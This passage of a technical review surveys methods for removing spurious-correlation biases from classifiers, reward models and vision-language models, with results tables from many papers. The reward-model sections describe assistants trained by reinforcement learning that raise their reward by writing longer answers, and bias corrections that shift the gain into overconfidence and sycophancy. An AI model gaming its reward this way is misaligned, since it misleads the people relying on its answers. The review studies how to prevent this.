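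- Colour is the intended feature, and 15% of the labels are wrong. Shape matches the label in 80% of the images from one source and 70% from the other, which averages 75%.

Once the sources are mixed, the two datasets are statistically identical, so a given method will learn the same thing from both, although the right answers are opposite. If the bias feature later matches the label in only 10% of images, a model that uses colour scores 10% in the first case and a model that uses shape scores 75%. In the second case, the colour model scores 85% and the shape model scores 10%. Lin and colleagues prove that the same kind of ambiguity exists for data in general, as long as the bias feature is related to the label.

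They tested this with real digit images, as did Pezeshki and colleagues. EIIL, shown in the table, infers groups from a standard model's errors. Invariant risk minimisation is given the true source of each image and is trained to find features that work equally well in both sources.

| Method | Experiment | Shape is intended | Colour is intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Lin and colleagues | 14.5 | 80.1 |
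| LfF | Lin and colleagues | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | Lin and colleagues | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation, with sources | Lin and colleagues | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Standard training | Pezeshki and colleagues | 37 | 85 |
| XRM with group DRO | Pezeshki and colleagues | 71 | 57 |

Only the method that was given the sources did well in both columns. EIIL used shape in both cases and LfF used colour, even in the case LfF was designed for. XRM helped when shape was the intended feature but did harm when colour was. Pezeshki and colleagues accept the conclusion and recommend XRM for problems where people want the model to ignore the feature it learns fastest.

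Every method without bias labels thus adds an assumption about what a bias looks like.

| Method | Assumption |
|---|---|
| LfF and JTT | The auxiliary model relies on the bias and misclassifies the examples that conflict with it |
| Utama and colleagues' rule | A confident model with 60–70% accuracy has learned mostly the bias |
| TAB | A helper model's training history differs between examples with and without the bias |
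| XRM | Confident mistakes on new examples come from the bias |
| uLA | A linear classifier on self-supervised features follows the bias |
| EVaLS | High loss is a sign that an example conflicts with the bias |
| Zhao and Zhang's method | The most confident predictions of a network trained on little data are on bias-aligned examples |
| NSF and CHORD | The bias is strong enough to move conflicting examples closer to another class |

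The NSF paper criticises methods that equate the bias with the simpler feature, because they fail if the task changes from recognising digits to recognising colours. It tests NSF's own assumption by swapping the roles of hair colour and gender in CelebA, and worst-group accuracy still rose, from 90.6% to 92.4%. CHORD raised it from 87.2% to 96.0% in the same test. These results show that the assumption holds for more than one task. They don't avoid the impossibility result, because swapping the roles changes the training labels, whereas in the digit example the images and labels stay the same and only the intended task differs.

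Lin and colleagues suggest using side information that is often available, such as the time or place of recording. Their method, ZIN, uses this information to divide the examples into groups, then compares the loss of one classifier shared by all groups with the loss of a separate classifier for each. It looks for the division that makes this difference largest, and trains the main model to use features for which the difference is small.

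Suppose shape is the intended feature and the date of each image identifies its source. A shared classifier based on colour has an average loss of 0.423. Separate classifiers for the two sources, where colour is right 80% and 90% of the time, could reduce that to 0.413. They would not reduce the loss for shape, which is right 75% of the time in both sources, so ZIN would penalise colour. If colour were equally reliable at all dates, the dates would not help, and someone would have to find other side information or label the bias.

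## Do debiased models stop encoding the bias?

Challenge sets and worst-group accuracy measure only a model's answers. Researchers need one test for whether a model that no longer follows the bias in its answers still represents it internally, and another for whether the model encodes more information about the intended feature than it did before debiasing.

A classification network's encoder turns the input into a list of numbers, called the representation, and its last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of those numbers. Suppose the representation of a Waterbirds image has just two numbers. The first is +1 if the bird looks like a waterbird and −1 if not, and the second is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. If the last layer gives them weights of 1 and 2, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the network classifies it as a landbird. With weights of 1 and 0,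 it scores +1 and is classified correctly. The network then no longer uses the background, but the second number still encodes it.

### Probing debiased models

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from a model's representation, without changing the model. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov probed BERT models they had trained on MNLI, SNLI and FEVER with debiased focal loss, the product of experts or confidence regularisation. The auxiliary models used for debiasing were hand-built, small (TinyBERT) or trained on little data.

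The linear probes predicted whether the second sentence contains a negation word, whether all its words occur in the first sentence, and whether it is a subsequence of the first. Half the examples in each probing set had the property being predicted.

Besides accuracy, they measured how easily a probe can learn the property. Imagine sending someone the yes-or-no labels of the probing set in blocks. A probe trained on the blocks already sent predicts the next block, and the better its predictions, the fewer bits the sender needs. The compression score is

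compression = bits needed without a probe / bits needed with the probe

Each label takes one bit to encode without a probe, so a score of 4 means a quarter of a bit per label with one. The table shows scores on MNLI next to accuracy on the HANS pairs that have the same property but aren't entailments.

| Training (auxiliary model) | Shared words: compression | Shared words: HANS | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: HANS |
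|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Standard | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Product (hand-built) | 4.0 | 65.3 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
| Debiased focal loss (hand-built) | 4.0 | 67.4 | 4.4 | 28.4 |
| Confidence regularisation (little data) | 4.6 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
| Product (TinyBERT, frozen) | 3.6 | 63.5 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| Debiased focal loss (TinyBERT, trained jointly) | 4.9 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |

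Every debiased model relied less on word overlap in its answers than the standard model did, but word overlap was easier to extract from the debiased model's representation. When Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened the debiasing by raising γ in the focal loss from 1 to 4, extraction became easier still. Probe results for nine other linguistic properties, such as tense, changed little on average.

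The pattern is weaker elsewhere. On FEVER, compression for negation words rose only from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31. On SNLI, two of the methods lowered compression for shared words while still improving HANS accuracy. Across seven combinations of dataset and property, the correlation between robustness and compression was positive in six (0.29 to 0.76) and negative in one (−0.26). Each correlation is based on six to eight models, too few for any to be significant at the 5% level. The experiments are good evidence that these losses don't remove the bias from the representation, but weaker evidence that more debiased models generally encode the bias more strongly.

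*Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) repeated the measurement on the same three datasets. All the earlier debiasing methods it compared made biases easier to extract than standard training did. Its own method, DCT, which targets the features themselves, made biases harder to extract.

### Why the loss leaves the bias in place

The debiasing losses depend only on the main model's output probabilities. They don't penalize the model for representing word overlap, so the last layer can meet the objective by weighting the representation differently.

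The losses may even reward encoding the bias. To determine that "mouse caught a cat" doesn't follow from "cat caught a mouse", a model has to detect that the words match and then compare their roles. A main model that has to cancel a bias-only model's errors also has to detect the examples where they occur, as in Clark and colleagues' experiment with an unreliable token. The probing results are consistent with both explanations but don't test them.

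Encoding a bias may not matter if the model's answers improve. Mendelson and Belinkov say that it isn't necessarily bad, and a model that could not represent negation would judge entailment poorly. A successful probe shows that information is available, but the model's answers may not depend on it.

The encoding matters more when people reuse the representation. A new last layer trained on biased data could relearn the bias, and if the bias feature is gender, anyone with access to the representation might be able to infer a person's gender.

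### Standard training often learns the intended feature

The opposite question is whether a biased model already encodes the intended feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on ordinary images and on images of birds against a plain grey background.

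| Training images with matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

The networks recognised the birds almost equally well without the misleading background. The third network's training data had no birds on the wrong background, so the bias had mainly affected how much the network relied on the background relative to the bird.

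The method that follows from this, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has four steps:

1. Train a network by standard training.
2. Freeze the encoder and discard the last layer.
3. Draw a held-out set with equally many examples from every group, and compute their representations.
4. Train a new last layer on these representations by logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights.

Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the last two steps ten times with different balanced samples and average the weights. The smallest group limits the sample size. On Waterbirds, the validation set has 133 waterbirds on each background, so a balanced sample has 532 images.

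The next table also includes new last layers trained on balanced samples of the original training data.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| New last layer, training data | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| New last layer, training data, with minority groups hidden from the encoder | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |
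| New last layer, held-out data (DFR) | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

DFR roughly matches group DRO except on MNLI, even though it needs bias labels only for the held-out set. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. DFR freezes the encoder, so a probe for the background would score the same before and after, and the whole gain comes from using the same representation differently.

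The examples used to fit the last layer should be new to the encoder as well as balanced. On three of the four datasets, leaving the minority groups out of the encoder's training and using them only to fit the last layer worked better than using them for both. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), who developed a similar method at the same time, attribute this to memorisation. In their plots of Waterbirds representations, the minority groups were better separated from the majority groups among unseen images than among training images. A last layer fitted to memorised examples therefore learns from representations that differ from those of new images.

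### Do robust training methods learn better features?

DFR can also be used to compare encoders, since a better representation of the intended feature should give higher accuracy after the last layer is replaced. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) applied DFR to networks from standard training, group DRO and two methods that reweight classes or groups.

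On Waterbirds, a model trained the standard way had 68.8% worst-group accuracy, and one trained with group DRO had 90.6%. After deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer, they reached 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no robust method beat standard training by more than one or two points after DFR. DFR also failed to improve the best group DRO models on most datasets, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal.

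Group DRO's advantage therefore comes mostly from its last layer. Izmailov and colleagues did not test the product of experts, LfF or JTT, so it is still unclear whether those methods improve the encoder.

They also trained last layers to predict the bias feature. During standard training on CelebA, gender became harder to predict from the representations of many models, even though these models relied heavily on gender in their answers. A model can therefore still use a bias that it has come to encode less. Mendelson and Belinkov found the opposite pattern, with models that used the bias less but encoded it more.

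### Finding the examples without bias labels

DFR still needs bias labels to balance the held-out set. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) found that retraining achieved 67% of the full gain, on average over four datasets, with a quarter as many worst-group examples as in a balanced set of the same size.

They therefore tried balancing only the classes, which requires no bias labels. In one experiment they trained the model on 95% of the data, then trained the last layer on the other 5%, balanced by class. This raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points over class-balanced training on all the data, with no tuning. It lowered accuracy on MNLI, probably because the encoder needed all the data there.

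Their second method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), uses an early-stopped model. It runs the early-stopped and the fully trained model on held-out examples and selects those on which their probabilities differ most, measured by

Σ_j f_j · log(f_j / g_j)

where f_j and g_j are the probabilities that the full and early-stopped models give to class j. Suppose a waterbird on land gets a "waterbird" probability of 0.1 from the early-stopped model and 0.6 from the full one. The score is 0.75. For a waterbird on water with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99, it is only 0.02. People then supply class labels for the selected examples, sometimes as few as 20, and SELF adjusts the existing last layer on them.

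| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced training of the whole network | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Class-balanced last layer | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| SELF, random examples | 91.1 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 65.0 |
| SELF, early-stopped model's mistakes | 92.2 | 80.4 | 65.8 | 73.3 |
| SELF, disagreement | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
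| DFR, with bias labels | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

Disagreement came close to DFR on all four datasets. Its advantage over JTT's rule of selecting mistakes is that it doesn't depend on which model is more biased. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell during training, so the early-stopped model was the less biased one, and its mistakes were a poor basis for selecting examples.

But examples chosen at random did about as well as those chosen by disagreement on CivilComments, and nearly as well on Waterbirds, whose held-out images are already balanced by background. The early-stopped model clearly helped only on CelebA and MNLI, and even there the results with random examples varied widely between runs. SELF also needs some bias labels to choose its settings.

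AFR, from Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, doesn't need a separate weak learner. It trains a network to convergence on 80% of the training data and uses the other 20% for the last layer. The network may have memorised the exceptions in its own training data, but it still misclassifies many new ones. Each held-out example gets a weight proportional to

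exp(−γ · p_y) / (number of held-out examples in class y)

where p_y is the network's probability for the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p_y = 0.05 counts about 37 times as much as one in the same class with p_y = 0.95. A penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one.

AFR reached 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA and 73.4% on MNLI. It added 6% to standard training time on average, compared with 205% for JTT. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues tuned it with bias labels, though five labelled images were nearly enough on Waterbirds.

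On CelebA, AFR gave too much weight to blond women, who greatly outnumber blond men and are also often misclassified. A neural network trained to find the best possible weights from the first model's predictions and the class labels couldn't balance the groups either. With true group labels, the same held-out data gave 86%. This limit would apply to any method that weights examples using only the first model's predictions and the class labels, including JTT.

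### Post hoc methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent work partly explains why retraining on ordinary held-out data helps. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that the evidence favoured better group balance in the held-out set as the explanation. They had first suspected that retraining counteracts neural collapse, the tendency of a fully trained network to give all training examples of a class nearly the same representation. They also show that class-balanced retraining and AFR both balance the groups implicitly.

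Other methods change how the last layer learns from the data. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) calculates how the weight of each example affects the trained model. This requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives, which is computationally feasible when only the last layer is trained.

Zheng, Ye and Zhang, in *ShortcutProbe* (2025), look for the shortcut inside the representation. They collect held-out examples that belong to different classes but get the same prediction, such as waterbirds and landbirds that the network all calls waterbirds. They then learn a small set of directions in the representation that is enough to produce that prediction. These directions might encode water, for example. The new last layer minimises

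λ · (loss on full representations) / (loss on the shortcut directions alone)

so it has to classify well while making the shortcut useless for prediction. It reached 90.8% on Waterbirds and 83.4% on CelebA, according to the comparison in the CHORD paper by Li and colleagues.

CHORD goes slightly beyond the last layer by shrinking some of the numbers in the frozen representation, but a probe could still use any number that isn't shrunk to zero. Once the representations are available, the correction takes 4.5 seconds on Waterbirds and 13.9 seconds on CelebA. CHORD also worked on a vision transformer, raising worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 39.7% to 87.4%.

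In the same comparison, CHORD scores 80.5% on CivilComments and DFR scores 70.1%, but this ten-point lead is probably not real. DFR's 70.1% comes from a version with 16 overlapping groups, while CHORD's score looks like a result from a simpler version with four groups, for which LaBonte and colleagues list 78.8% for DFR. Using 78.8% would reduce CHORD's average lead over DFR on the four benchmarks from 3.0 points to 0.8, though matching DFR without bias labels would still be a strong result.

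### Is a new last layer enough?

All these methods need an encoder that has learned the intended feature, and on Waterbirds much of that learning comes from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues trained only a new last layer on an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 and reached 88.2% on Waterbirds. They warn against using Waterbirds as a main test of feature learning. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights, DFR reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds but 85.0% on CelebA, which has far more training images.

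*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) adds a theoretical reason for doubt. It proves that a two-layer network trained by gradient descent can learn the bias feature quickly while its representation of the intended feature barely changes from its starting point. The proof doesn't cover pretrained networks, which may start with a good representation of the intended feature.

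Very strong biases can also keep the encoder from learning the intended feature. Kirichenko and colleagues revisited Shah and colleagues' images of a digit above a car or truck. When digit and vehicle were 95% or 99% correlated, a new last layer identified the vehicle almost as accurately as a network trained on vehicles alone. At 100% correlation, its accuracy was about the same as the 61.4% reached by a last layer trained on the features of a network that had learned only digits. Standard training had apparently taught the encoder little about vehicles.

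Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that, on medical data, DFR can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to the bias. Higher worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the new last layer doesn't use the bias feature.

For texture bias, retraining the whole network helps much more than retraining only the last layer. When an image's shape and texture suggested different classes, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 followed the shape in 21.4% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images with altered textures. Training the entire network on those images gave 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1% with the new last layer and to 60.3% with the fully retrained network.

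## Do these methods carry over to large language models and reward models?

Most of the language experiments so far used BERT. Current language models are many times larger, and people fine-tune them briefly or only prompt them. Prompting has no training loss to modify, so neither family of methods applies to it directly. It is unclear how much fine-tuned models still rely on these biases, and which auxiliary models would be weak enough to reveal them.

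### Robustness from pretraining

Larger pretrained models already relied less on word overlap in 2020. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned five models without any debiasing. The table shows their accuracy.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 40.6 |
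| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 39.5 |

Tu and colleagues attribute the gains on HANS to a few counterexamples in the training data. MNLI contains 727 pairs in which every word of the second sentence occurs in the first but the label isn't entailment, and pretrained models generalise well from such pairs. When they removed the non-entailment pairs with the most shared words, up to 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models fell to near-chance accuracy on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples made no difference.

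Performance on PAWS improved little because models need more examples to learn its longer, more complex sentences, and QQP has only 247 similar counterexamples. Pretraining therefore helps a model learn from bias-conflicting examples, but the training data must still include them.

Longer training also helped BERT on HANS, where its accuracy kept rising until about the tenth epoch, while its accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three. Developers often fine-tune large models for only one to three epochs. If large models learn exceptions as slowly as BERT, a main model trained this briefly is itself stopped early, and an auxiliary model stopped even earlier may differ little from it.

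### Shortcuts in current models

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, looked for shortcuts in eight large language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by prompting them with sentence pairs from which some words were missing. They measured how much of each model's performance remained:

share retained = (accuracy with words removed − chance) / (accuracy on full sentences − chance)

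The open model OLMo 3 32B retained 70% on MNLI without nouns, so its accuracy fell only from 89% to about 73%. It retained 19% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer cues. The 7-billion-parameter version retained 68% on MNLI, so size made little difference.

The models might have memorised MNLI, so the researchers also tested them on new pairs, 168 in MNLI's style and 148 without its best-known cues. When the researchers removed nouns, all eight models retained more on the MNLI-style pairs (50–75%) than on the others (37–57%). When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes cues such as "not" and "never", all seven models tested retained less on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others.

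So large models can use the same give-away words as BERT. But when given the full sentences, they scored 93–100% on both kinds of pair, so these words rarely led them to a wrong answer. These pairs were easier than MNLI's own, and most had only one annotator.

No one appears to have published a test of the product of experts or *Just Train Twice* on a current large language model using HANS or a similar challenge set. Even the 2026 comparison by Ravuru and Srivastava used BERT and RoBERTa.

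### Reward models and long answers

Researchers have applied ensembles to larger models mainly in reward modelling. To train an assistant from human preferences, developers ask people which of two answers to a prompt is better. A reward model, usually a language model that outputs a single number, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly.

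Reward models tend to favour long answers. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the preferred answer is the longer one in 66% of its test pairs. The figure is 58% in the test set that *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) took from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers.

This bias is much weaker than the one in Waterbirds, because a third or more of the pairs conflict with it. But Chen and colleagues' standard reward model still ranked 86.8% of pairs correctly when the preferred answer was longer and only 39.3% when it was shorter. Reinforcement learning can magnify the problem, because the assistant can raise its score by writing more.

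### A product of experts for comparisons

A reward model r usually learns from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A is preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

This is a classification with two classes, "A is better" and "B is better". A product of experts adds the two models' log-odds, so with a bias model b the ensemble becomes

P(A is preferred to B) = σ([r(A) − r(B)] + [b(A) − b(B)])

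Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability for the answer that people preferred. Suppose b scores the longer answer one point higher and the main model scores both answers equally. The gradient with respect to the main model's score difference then has size 0.27 if people preferred the longer answer and 0.73 if they preferred the shorter one. In standard training it would be 0.50 in both cases. The class prior is no longer a problem, because the order of the two answers is arbitrary and each class therefore has probability one half. The independence assumption is doubtful, though, since longer answers often contain more information.

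Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used this idea with a main reward model of 7 billion parameters and a bias expert of 560 million. Both models train together, and only the main one scores answers during reinforcement learning. The paper's formula takes the logarithm of each reward, which is undefined for negative rewards, so the sum of scores above is the most natural reading.

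The bias expert receives the whole answer rather than just its length. Shen and colleagues steer it towards length by making it small, training it at a higher learning rate, and adding random noise to its input. The noise disrupts the meaning of the words but leaves their number unchanged. The expert is therefore a weak learner, although Shen and colleagues chose the noise with a known bias in mind.

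The next table gives the average length of the assistants' answers to prompts from Anthropic's data, probably in characters.

| Assistant | Before reinforcement learning | With standard reward model | With main expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 502 | 513 | 507 |
| LLaMA | 468 | 503 | 485 |
| Alpaca | 513 | 689 | 586 |

The product of experts removed between 51% and 59% of the growth in length. Human judges preferred the resulting Alpaca assistant to the one trained with the standard reward model, with a win rate of 57.5% when ties count as half. With GPT-4 as judge, the win rate was 59.6%. The human evaluation was small, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs.

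The correlation between reward and length also fell, from 0.39 to 0.24 for BLOOMZ, 0.26 to 0.24 for LLaMA and 0.18 to 0.14 for Alpaca. Alpaca's standard reward model had the weakest correlation of the three, yet its answers lengthened the most. A reward model's correlation with length on fixed answers therefore poorly predicts how much answers will lengthen during reinforcement learning.

So much of the growth may have remained because the bias expert has no loss of its own. The training loss depends only on the sum of the two scores, so the main expert can keep part of the preference for length. Clark and colleagues had the same problem when they trained two models together without an independence step.

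At this scale, an auxiliary model larger than BERT can still be weak, because weakness depends on the task as well as the model's size. In a test with BLOOMZ models of several sizes, the 560-million-parameter bias expert, about five times the size of BERT, learned little of the task. It ranked 56.4% of pairs correctly, about as well as always choosing the longer answer would do on Zhao and colleagues' test set. A bias expert with 7.1 billion parameters reached 66.7%, within a point of the main expert.

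### Separating length inside one model

ODIN needs no second network. Chen and colleagues give one reward model two outputs, a quality score Q and a length score L, both computed from the same internal representation. The ranking loss again adds the scores:

−log σ([Q(preferred) + L(preferred)] − [Q(rejected) + L(rejected)])

This is a product of experts, but ODIN adds terms that separate the two outputs. One rewards a high correlation between L and the token count and penalises any correlation between Q and the token count. Another keeps the two outputs' weight vectors at right angles. After training, Chen and colleagues discard L. The method belongs to the hand-built family because people have to name the bias, but they don't have to label length by hand.

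With a 7-billion-parameter model, ODIN lowered the Kendall rank correlation between reward and answer length from 0.42 to 0.01, while overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the reward model was still more accurate when the preferred answer was longer (82.4%) than when it was shorter (45.4%). Some of the remaining gap may be legitimate, if the longer answers were better for other reasons.

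Zhao and colleagues object that ODIN measures only a linear relation between reward and length. Their method, FiMi-RM, comes closest to the original bias-only models, because its auxiliary network receives nothing but the length:

1. Train a reward model in the standard way.
2. Train the small network to predict the reward from the length alone, allowing a curved relation.
3. Continue training the reward model on human preferences, with a penalty on any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. The two models take turns, switching every eight steps.

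The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened. The table compares the methods on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from 2024. For the last two columns, Zhao and colleagues trained an assistant on each reward model's preferences. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the trained assistant's responses to those of the same assistant before this training, corrected for length.

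| Reward model | Accuracy, longer answer preferred | Accuracy, shorter answer preferred | Win rate | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.7 | 56.9 | 58.6 | 254 |
| Fixed penalty per token | 79.8 | 59.0 | 57.7 | 227 |
| ODIN | 78.6 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 244 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6 | 65.7 | 62.2 | 174 |

FiMi-RM narrowed the accuracy gap from 24 points to 8, while overall accuracy barely changed (70.1% to 69.8%). On Gemma2-9B, the gap fell from 33 points to 3. The comparison leaves out Shen and colleagues' product of experts. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may really prefer some longer answers, in which case a correlation of zero would be the wrong target.

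### Other recent methods for reward models

Most newer methods replace the ensemble with another technique, though they still start from biases that people can describe.

- *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trains an estimator to predict a bias attribute from the reward model's representation, and trains the reward model to make that prediction harder. It needs the attribute for every pair, which amounts to a bias label.
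- *DynaCF* (2026) is a form of reweighting without an auxiliary model. It changes the surface of an answer but not its meaning, and gives a pair less weight if the difference in reward shifts a lot.
- *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) adds rewritten answers to the training data. A measure of the preference for length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, compared with 33.7% for people.
- *BiasReducer* (2026) edits reward models that already exist. Over five of them, one version raised average accuracy on three bias benchmarks by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points.

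*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) criticises ODIN and similar methods because they generally address a single bias that researchers have to identify first. A weak learner could find the bias without that step, but the closest attempt for reward models, Shen and colleagues' bias expert, was designed for length bias.

### When another bias takes over

Correcting one bias in a reward model can strengthen another, as with the two colours in Colored MNIST. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token. With the strongest penalty, average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without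 the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

The researchers used a penalty rather than an ensemble, but a product of experts that removes only length also leaves the other biases in place. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the true rewards are known. The difference shows only in the answers an assistant produces after optimising against the corrected reward. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence of this kind. They recommend testing with at least two different starting models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user) together.

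### Vision-language models

Models that take both images and text can answer from the text alone, as the older question-answering models did. In *Language Bias in LVLMs*, Chen and Li (2026) measured this while fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 vision-language model, and found that the probability of the correct response rose almost as much without the image as with it.

Their remedy resembles a question-only model, except that the main model plays both parts. They hide the image, compute the probability of the response y from the instruction x alone, and penalise any change from the model before fine-tuning:

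penalty = | log P(y | x) − log P_before(y | x) |

This approach assumes that the earlier model has little language bias. On the 7-billion-parameter model, most benchmark scores changed by less than two points, and the largest gain in accuracy was about four points. A stronger version for preference training cut the rate of made-up content on one benchmark by 27%.

*Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization* (2025) also hides part of the input, masking the image or the text to produce biased answers, such as calling a polar bear brown. It then trains the model to prefer the unbiased answers. Both methods belong to the bias-only family because people decide in advance which part of the input causes the bias.

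Larger size alone doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested 194 models that match images with text. Model size correlated with overall performance (0.68) but not with performance under several biases at once (0.05), and in controlled comparisons, worst-group accuracy was 4.2% lower on average for larger models. Training data mattered more. Carefully selected datasets outperformed unfiltered ones of the same size by up to 25%.

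Fine-tuning may help with biases that nobody has targeted. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 misleading patterns from real questions about images and found that fine-tuning on synthetic examples of some patterns improved accuracy on others. People still have to find and illustrate a range of biases, but these need not include the particular one that later affects a model.
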